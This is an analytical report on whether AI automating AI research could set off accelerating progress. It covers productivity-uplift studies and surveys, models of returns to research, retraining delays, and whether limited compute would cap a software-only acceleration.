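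The most careful evidence comes from two experiments described by METR (2026). Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had overestimated AI's time savings by about 40 percentage points. The tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is mostly of historical interest, but the misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

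The second experiment began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first experiment and 4% for the 47 new ones. Dividing the time without AI by the time with it gives uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both intervals include zero effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

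METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some also found it hard to record their time, because they worked on other things while their agents ran. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the people and tasks that AI helps most.

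Surveys reach those people but depend on self-reports. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question, and made them three times as fast. The gain in speed exceeds the gain in value partly because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, but the project gains little if it doesn't much need the dashboard.

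Even the estimates of value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged AI's effect in 2025, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, when METR's first experiment was finding a slowdown, although that experiment studied different people.

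The respondents expected a fairly modest rise in the value of their work, from 2x in March 2026 to 2.5x a year later. If the uplift above 1x doubled every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes for coding, the value would reach about 6x by then.

The highest figure comes from Anthropic, which polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered projects they would have worked on anyway, which should remove some of the inflation from low-value tasks. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower.

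Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the productivity gain was close to 4x. On a straightforward reading, 4x would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as having all its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. By that definition, the author's low-confidence guess was 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

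A true uplift of 4x would move his median for the Automated Coder from about four years away to about 1.3 years away. Few other measurements could change a forecast that much, so it is frustrating that the best public evidence is a poll. For spring 2026, an uplift between 1.4x and 2x seems most reasonable, perhaps somewhat higher at the leading companies.

### What AI companies report about their own work

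AI companies can also measure how much of their work AI does. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. Anthropic also tracks how much of its research and development Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues.

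These shares don't translate directly into speed. If AI did its share of the work instantly, a 26% share would speed up the work 1.35x, and an 80% share would speed it up 5x. The results differ so much because writing code is only one part of an engineer's job, and Claude can write most of the code for a project that a person still directs closely. The 1.35x could be too low because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or too high because supervision takes time.

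METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found a similar problem when it estimated time savings from transcripts of seven METR staff members' coding sessions. The transcripts leave out the work people do without AI, so the estimated savings probably exceed the overall uplift.

Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI in July 2026, the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company wouldn't use scarce compute this way unless it expected a benefit. But the starting share was probably tiny, and the growth doesn't show how much research OpenAI got from it. In OpenAI's own task data from October, its agents still failed at most of the longer tasks, which suggests that plenty of human work remained.

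### From faster coding to faster AI progress

A large coding speed-up shrinks at each step on the way to faster AI progress. The first step is from coding to everything that researchers do. If coding takes a share *c* of their time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, their work as a whole speeds up by

$$L = \frac{1}{(1-c) + c/k}$$

If coding takes 40% of their time and AI makes it five times as fast, *L* is 1.47. Even if coding took no time, *L* would be only 1.67, because the other 60% would take as long as before.

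The second step is turning researchers' work into better algorithms, which also requires experiments. Redwood Research estimates that algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of *L*^0.55 × *E*^0.45, where *L* is the labour speed-up and *E* is the factor by which experimental compute grows. With no extra compute, a labour speed-up of 1.47x makes algorithms improve 1.24 times as fast.

Finally, algorithms account for only about two-thirds of AI progress on Redwood Research's estimate, and larger training runs account for the rest. With unchanged compute, the whole formula is

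$$\text{speed-up in AI progress} = \tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

In this example, AI progress is 1.16 times as fast as before. Making coding *five times* as fast has made AI progress 16% faster.

The author considers any exponent on labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The next table applies the formula to several of the uplift estimates, treating each as a speed-up of everything researchers do. This overstates the experimental result, which covers only coding tasks.

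| Labour speed-up | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x (METR, returning developers) | 1.04x | 1.07x | 1.09x |
| 1.55x (Redwood Research, best guess) | 1.09x | 1.18x | 1.24x |
| 2x (METR survey, top of the range) | 1.15x | 1.31x | 1.42x |
| 4x (Anthropic poll) | 1.34x | 1.76x | 2.09x |

Spending shares give some reason to prefer the lower exponents. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. At an exponent of one-third, a 4x labour speed-up makes AI progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

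The same uncertainty affects estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace of AI progress, Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Redwood Research puts the requirement at about 5.3x and believes the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8x. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. If that means 40x, the exponent is about 0.25. Redwood Research was very sceptical of a requirement that high, although 0.25 is only slightly below the range it considers plausible.

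With an exponent of 0.55, the formula implies that the 1.7-fold acceleration at Anthropic that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's November report requires a labour speed-up of about 3.7x, close to what Anthropic's staff had claimed in March. If the true speed-up in spring was 1.55x, the speed-up minus one must have doubled about every three months since then, which is faster than even Anthropic's own surveys suggest. Anthropic's staff may have been nearer the truth in March than Redwood Research thought, labour may matter more than the formula assumes, or the November estimate may be too high.

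## When software improvement would sustain its own acceleration

Even if AI did all AI research, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. In 2025, METR had asked how likely the growth of effective compute was to triple in speed by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, said 8%. Cunningham and colleagues cite both forecasts. The nine months of fast progress between them probably explain part of the gap, but the forecasts also cover different things, since Clark's is about automation and METR's is about acceleration.

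In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design an even better machine, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from the same passage. Good's conclusion doesn't follow, because he left out how much better each machine would be and how long it would take to build. If the first machine improves on its predecessor by 10%, the next by 5% and the one after by 2.5%, with the gains continuing to halve, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

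### The Jones model

Most attempts to fill in the missing numbers use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, it has the same form as Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms, but covers all research effort and not only experiments:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* is again algorithmic efficiency, *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* sets how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* corresponds to their *φ* and sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

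Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Suppose *λ* and *β* are both 1. After efficiency doubles, the same researchers improve it at half the previous percentage rate, and the company needs twice as many to keep up the old pace. Better algorithms don't produce more human researchers, so with a fixed human staff, growth fades whenever *β* is above zero.

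AI researchers are different. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so research effort rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *R* = *kA* into the equation gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where *c* combines the constants. Everything now depends on whether *λ* is larger than *β*. Researchers usually state this as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, and call it the return to research. The next table uses a *λ* of 1 and starts with efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, a recent estimate of its current pace.

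| Outcome | β | r | Each doubling takes | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 1.25 | 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | About 9 years |
| Steady | 1 | 1 | As long as the last | Just under 4 years |
| Accelerating | 0.8 | 1.25 | 13% less than the last | Just over 2 years |

AI has fully automated research in all three rows, but progress speeds up in only one. Even in the fading row, efficiency grows a thousandfold in nine years without extra hardware.

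### Estimates of the return to research

Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) as evidence that past software progress was not strong enough to accelerate without additional feedback loops. That finding applies to a fixed amount of research effort. It implies that *β* is above zero, which almost everyone accepts, but *r* could still be above 1 once better software supplies the researchers.

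*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. According to Chan and colleagues, its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest, for language models, has a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both include 1, and the wider of the two runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

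Papers are a crude measure of effort. A count of language papers misses ideas that came from elsewhere, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI's own inputs after late 2022. Its compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, which is 3.7-fold, and its staff at 0.85, or 2.3-fold. Compute made up roughly two-thirds of the research budget. Training efficiency in the industry grew at about 1.1, or threefold. If progress has been steady, the return to research is the growth of the output divided by the weighted growth of the inputs:

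$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

This is about half the estimate for language models from paper counts. It leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, and including it would raise *r*. (Both methods also assume that compute wouldn't hold the AI researchers back. On Ho and Whitfill's simplest allowance for that, every estimate falls by two-thirds.)

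Chan and colleagues list further errors that could make estimates of *r* too high or too low. Compute grew quickly throughout the period the data cover, so some gains credited to software may have needed the extra hardware, which would make *r* too high. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make it too low. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. If no number of ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one, rising capability is worth more than the model assumes.

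These errors are too large for the data to show whether the true value of *r* is above or below 1. If compute is not a constraint, which is a big assumption, *r* seems at least as likely to be modestly above 1 as below it.

### How fast progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues illustrate an *r* above 1 by averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% (2^(−0.39)) as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. In the equation, efficiency becomes infinite two months later.

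The tenfold speed comes only at the end of the 17 months. Over that period, efficiency grows about 370-fold, which would take 38 months at today's pace, so the acceleration saves 21 months. That is a big change for someone who expects a milestone in 2032, but a much smaller one for someone who expects it during 2027.

The calculation uses a *λ* of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. Ord gives 1 as the upper limit for *λ*. With *λ* at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17, and with *λ* at 0.5 it takes 44. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how soon the acceleration becomes noticeable depends heavily on *λ*.

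The starting speed is just as doubtful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day, so if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run, it could do the work of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction. In the Jones model with a *λ* of 1.40, replacing 2,000 people with this workforce would make progress 400,000 times as fast, and efficiency would double every 30 seconds.

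Nobody believes that. Economists have tested the model on inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Chan and colleagues sensibly leave out the jump and start from today's pace, but some jump would presumably occur. As Ord notes, Davidson and Houlden (2025) avoid the sudden switch by using a mixed workforce in which AI's share rises as AI becomes more efficient. That is closer to what is happening inside AI companies now.

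### The condition in terms of capability

Counting AI researchers also misses most of what people mean by an intelligence explosion, which is AI getting smarter, not just more numerous. Cunningham and colleagues put capability into the loop directly. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

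$$\underbrace{\frac{g_A}{g_R}}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{R,C}}_{\substack{\text{response of research}\\ \text{effort to capability}}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\substack{\text{response of capability}\\ \text{to efficiency}}} > 1$$

The first term is *r* again, measured as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort includes people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled every year, so *r* is 1.

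For the third term, they define capability *C* as *e* raised to the power of the ECI score. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling and 15 per tenfold increase. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as extra compute does, so the third term is 6.5.

The second term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching models alone would have had to make Anthropic about 15% more productive at research.

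Following a one-point gain through the loop explains the test. The gain raises research effort by 15%, which eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient. That efficiency adds 6.5 × 0.15, or about one more point. If the loop produces less than a full point, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

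$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9% per point. That is well short of 15%, even though 4x is probably too high.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9%, each point gained for some other reason, such as a larger training run, produces another 0.56 of a point, which produces another 0.32, and so on, totaling 2.3 points. If the loop stayed at that strength for long enough, the pace of progress would rise to 2.3 times what it would be without AI's help and stay there. METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress was running at roughly twice its historical pace therefore doesn't show that the company has passed the threshold. Forecasts of an early Superhuman AI Researcher don't require passing it either, though it matters more for how quickly the later milestones follow.

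### How fragile the calibration is

Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and changing only the rate of algorithmic progress can reverse the result. They list several published estimates of that rate besides the threefold one. The next table applies the formula to each, with the other inputs unchanged. The last column gives the minimum uplift over 16 points needed to meet the condition, *e*^(16/(6.5*r*)).

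| Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Effort needed per ECI point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (pretraining at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% | 19x |
| 3x (pretraining) | 1.00 | 15% | 12x |
| 3.5x (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13–14% | 9x |
| 10x (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 7% | 3.2x |

Anson Ho's 2026 tenfold estimate halves the threshold. Anthropic's reported 4x would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the 1.4x to 2x from METR's survey of technical workers still would not.

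But the tenfold estimate fits badly with the other inputs. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold, effective compute grows 50-fold. At 6.5 points per unit of the logarithm of effective compute, the ECI should gain about 25 points a year, but it has gained only 14 or 15. Lowering 6.5 to 3.8 would bring the predicted gain in line with the actual one, but it would also raise the threshold to about 12%, again above the 9% estimate. So the condition probably didn't hold in early 2026, although the margin is small and outsiders know little about how much compute companies have used for training since 2024.

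The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues infer it from headcounts, which include people who aren't researchers, and from the growth in the number of chips. They leave out the compute that runs AI systems that do research because nobody has published its share of spending. OpenAI has increased the share of its research compute used for coding agents 100-fold, which suggests total effort is now growing more than threefold a year. If effort grew fivefold a year and efficiency still only tripled, the return to research would drop to 0.68 and the threshold would rise to 23%.

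The 6.5 figure is the best-measured input, but it was measured for compute. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs far more than small ones, much as Erdil argues. The 6.5 is therefore probably too high when compute is constant, which is the case the condition describes.

The weakest input is the estimate of how much research effort rises with capability. The 4x figure came from users of Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8. The survey also asked about staff output, and research depends on more than staff. If research effort rises with the 0.55 power of labour, which is Redwood Research's central estimate, the same 4x implies that effort rises by less than 5% per point.

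However, an average over 16 points could greatly understate the response to the latest ones. If uplift had gone from 2x to 4x over the last four points, each of those points would have raised it by about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

When the ECI gains 15 points a year, the threshold of 15% per point requires AI's uplift to research effort to grow tenfold every year. Kokotajlo assumes that coding uplift doubles every five months, which gives at most 5.3-fold growth a year. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time of 3.5 months, which gives almost 11-fold growth a year once uplift is large. That would just exceed the threshold, but only if all other research work speeds up as much as coding does.

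Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the response, which gives less support to short timelines. They multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI by *γ*, which measures how much a more capable AI researcher is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Published estimates imply a *γ* of 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would not be enough. These estimates rest on a 2023 study of much weaker models, so they could easily be out of date.

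### Temporary spurts

Passing the threshold once wouldn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because any of the three terms can fall as AI improves. The most likely cause is that the parts of research AI does well run out of room for improvement.

Some parts of the software have very little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If it already uses half of what the chip can do, better code can at most double the speed. Doubling efficiency is worth 4.5 ECI points, less than four months of growth at the recent pace. If AI could perfect the steps that use 90% of the compute but not the remaining 10%, efficiency could rise tenfold, worth 15 points or about a year of growth. Either gain would look dramatic while it lasted but bring later milestones forward by only months.

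METR has seen something like this on a small scale. In a public contest to train the small language model NanoGPT as fast as possible, each 1% gain in speed from human contributors cost about $2,500. An AI agent found its first improvements for less, but had mostly stopped finding more after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agent to an apple picker who quickly takes everything within reach and gains almost nothing by searching longer.

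The result, which METR published in July 2026, before the latest models, comes from one run of the agent and from interviews with contributors about their costs. It is evidence against the idea that a company could accelerate progress by running ever more copies of the same AI. It is only weak evidence about smarter AI, because a better model might find improvements that this one couldn't. If each new model gets further than the last before its progress stalls, gains in capability could still lead to further gains.

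### Retraining time

The Jones model assumes that every improvement immediately makes the AI researchers better. In reality a company has to build the improvement into a new model first. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it changes what kind of growth is possible. He replaces the continuous equation with one that moves in steps:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

*A*ₙ is the AI's ability after *n* rounds of improvement, and *f* gives the gain from each round. If every round takes three months, there are only 20 rounds in five years, and each adds a finite amount. Ability can then grow faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite by a particular date. That would require the rounds to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

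Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case of self-sustaining acceleration in 1985. If AI did the work of doubling computer speeds, and ran on the computers it was improving, the first doubling might take two years, the next one year and the next six months. If each doubling continued to take half as long as the last, the total time would never exceed four years. If the doublings instead took 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total time would grow without limit.

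Ord considers it highly unlikely that the generation time can approach zero. The possible loops take anywhere from seconds (changing the software around a model) to decades (replacing the machines that print chips). The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they should run out of improvements early if nothing else changes. Eth and Davidson explored AI that keeps shortening its own training but don't suggest this could go on forever.

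Chan and colleagues say the main training run of a leading model can take three months or more. In their accelerating scenario, each doubling of efficiency from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about 16 days. AI researchers would have to benefit from each gain long before a new training run could finish.

The effect of this delay is easy to estimate in the same scenario if we assume that the AI researchers improve only when a new model is released, and that each model includes everything discovered by then.

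| Researchers improve | Time for a 370-fold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Continuously | 17 months |
| Every month | 21 months |
| Every three months | 27 months |
| Never, with progress at today's pace | 38 months |

A three-month cycle removes about half of the time the acceleration had saved. The real delay could be longer, because discoveries made during a training run may have to wait for the next one. It could also be shorter, because companies can update an existing model repeatedly with further training, which is closer to the monthly row, and because more efficient training lets a new model reach a given level sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go. On these numbers, retraining would slow the acceleration significantly, but it wouldn't stretch it from two years to twenty.

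Ord's distinction also matters for reading trends. If a capability measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but stay finite at every date. A steadily bending trend in METR's time horizon implies an infinite horizon in 2029, but that would show only that AI had become perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the test. The AI could still learn slowly or lack originality.

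Ord thinks a likely course for growth has four phases. Growth starts as the exponential that human researchers produce, then speeds up as AI takes over and the generation time falls. It settles into a much faster exponential when that time can't fall any further, and levels off as the room for improvement runs out. Growth accelerates only in the second phase, and how long that phase lasts depends on how far companies can shorten their training cycles. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report how long the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it each take.

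## Whether limited compute would stop a software-only acceleration

A software-only acceleration requires automated researchers to do more research on the same chips. But most AI research is experimental, and experiments take compute. Researchers seldom know in advance whether a change to a training method will help, so they train models with and without it. If a company ran millions of automated researchers on fixed hardware, most of them might soon be waiting for results, and the chips running them couldn't run experiments at the same time.

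Researchers could postpone a compute bottleneck by skipping the least useful experiments and stopping failing ones early. Sceptics reply that these compute savings run out while new ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows again. How much of the acceleration remains depends on how well extra thinking can replace the experiments that researchers lack the compute to run.

### A thousand times the researchers

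Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the trade-off with a standard formula from economics, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*F* is research effort, *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour (human or AI) and *γ* is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

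Suppose labour and compute both start at 1, and labour rises to 1,000 while compute stays fixed. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1000), or almost exactly 2.

| Elasticity | Research effort, equal weights | Research effort, two-thirds weight on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 1.5x |
| 1 | 32x | 10x |
| 2 | 266x | 126x |

The last column uses Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of an AI company's research budget. At an elasticity of 0.5, effort has practically reached its ceiling, and even a billion times the researchers wouldn't raise it above 2x. An elasticity of 2 can't be literally right over such a range either, because with equal weights it implies that a thousand times the researchers with no compute at all would still produce 250 times today's research effort.

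Whitfill and Wu also work out how the elasticity affects the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Above 1, the condition is unchanged. At exactly 1, labour's weight multiplies the return to research, so a weight of one-third puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below the threshold. Below 1, progress can't keep accelerating unless each discovery makes the next one easier, and in that case human researchers alone could have started the process.

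### What company spending implies

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as prices changed. If the price of compute halves relative to wages and a company responds by using twice as much compute per employee, the elasticity is 1. Using four times as much implies an elasticity of 2, and using 1.4 times as much implies 0.5. The data cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and DeepSeek at various times from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 company-years, although the date ranges in the paper add up to only 25.

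The first version of the estimate treats all research compute alike, regardless of the size of the companies' models. It gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that halving the price of compute relative to labor is associated with about six times as much compute per employee. If this estimate is right, cognitive work could easily replace experiments.

The second version counts near-frontier experiments instead, dividing research compute by the compute the company uses to train its models. As models grow, useful experiments have to grow too, so the same chips can run fewer of them. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

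The two versions disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, since training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies shifted their spending towards compute as its price fell, which is consistent with compute being able to replace staff. They also spent a growing share on near-frontier experiments even as the price of these rose, which is consistent with such experiments being essential.

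Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Even with the larger of the paper's standard errors, the 95% ranges are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, which are on opposite sides of 1. Whitfill and Wu also reran both versions with different data and methods.

| Data or method | Compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
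| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. That seems generous to the first version, where calculating compute prices differently moves the estimated elasticity from well above 1 to slightly below. But an elasticity of 0.89 would hardly matter in practice, because with equal weights it allows research effort to rise almost 300-fold.

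The bigger problem is that the researchers couldn't observe research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Epoch AI also found that final runs made up less than half of research and development compute spending at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

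Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias either estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could bias both. The second estimate, −0.10, is especially vulnerable because, with a fixed ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments never varies in the data and the same training compute figures appear on both sides of the equation. The estimate therefore reflects how headcount moved with prices at a given level of training compute, and can't show how companies responded to having more or fewer experiments.

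The other inputs are rough too. Headcounts include staff who do no research, many wage figures come from job adverts and salary websites, and the choice of chips involves guesswork.

In a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu describe their own findings as "inconclusive". The data are poor, and it is unclear whether larger training runs increase the experimental compute that research needs. The two versions assume opposite answers, so better price data alone wouldn't settle the matter.

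### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues offer the best evidence for Erdil's claim that important software innovations work only with a lot of compute, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from a 2024 estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the sources of that gain.

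In the first experiments, researchers took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones. Most changes made less than a twofold difference to the compute needed for a given accuracy. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Including published estimates for untested innovations still brought the total reduction to less than 100-fold.

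They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. If that trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage at that scale is 352-fold. A better balance between model size and data, which DeepMind worked out in 2022, multiplies the gain by 3.7 at that scale, and all other improvements multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, 88% of the total comes from the Transformer and the better balance, the two changes whose value depends on scale.

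The same method can therefore look better every year without anyone improving it. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers that differ only in how much compute companies use to train them. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because training compute grows, but it doesn't grow when they are compared with an ordinary Transformer.

If hardware stopped growing, this kind of progress would stop too. Cunningham and colleagues infer from the findings that algorithms for the main training run improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. The lower rate is a rough guide to algorithmic progress with little new hardware. If compute grew 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 1.5-fold, effective compute would grow 2.1-fold a year, compared with 17.5-fold on the recent trend. A time horizon that now doubles every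 four months would then take about 15 months to double.

Fixed hardware could also make new methods harder to find. A method that pays off only at large scale looks unremarkable or even harmful in a small test, so researchers may discard it. Josephson similarly concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that improve capabilities most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

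Gundlach and colleagues' numbers depend on a long extrapolation. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than the leading models of 2023. A small error in estimating how LSTMs scale would change the 352-fold figure a lot, and researchers have put little effort into scaling LSTMs well. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning and long reasoning became major sources of progress. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size.

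Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of such a dependence. In it, capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the level of compute. If compute stands at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until more chips arrive.

They also suggest a more hopeful explanation for the evidence. Perhaps companies found methods that suit large budgets because their budgets were growing. They had little reason to look for methods that get ever more out of a fixed amount of compute, as academic researchers already do to some extent. AI researchers stuck with fixed hardware would look for such methods. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, we can infer little from the past rate of progress about the rate once hardware is fixed.

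### Getting more research from the same chips

Tom Davidson makes the fullest case that limited compute would not stop a software-only acceleration in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that researchers could learn from smaller experiments, choose experiments more carefully, stop them earlier and write more efficient code. They could also improve the software around a finished model, which needs few large experiments. Limited compute would have to constrain all of these methods to stop an acceleration.

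He also objects to borrowing the elasticity from other industries. Economists' estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, and a study of US manufacturing found 0.7. When the elasticity is below 1, even unlimited labour can't raise research effort above *γ*^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

| Elasticity | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, two-thirds weight on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 1.5x |
| 0.7 (US manufacturing) | 5x | 2.6x |
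| 0.83 | 32x | 7.6x |
| 0.87 | 102x | 15x |

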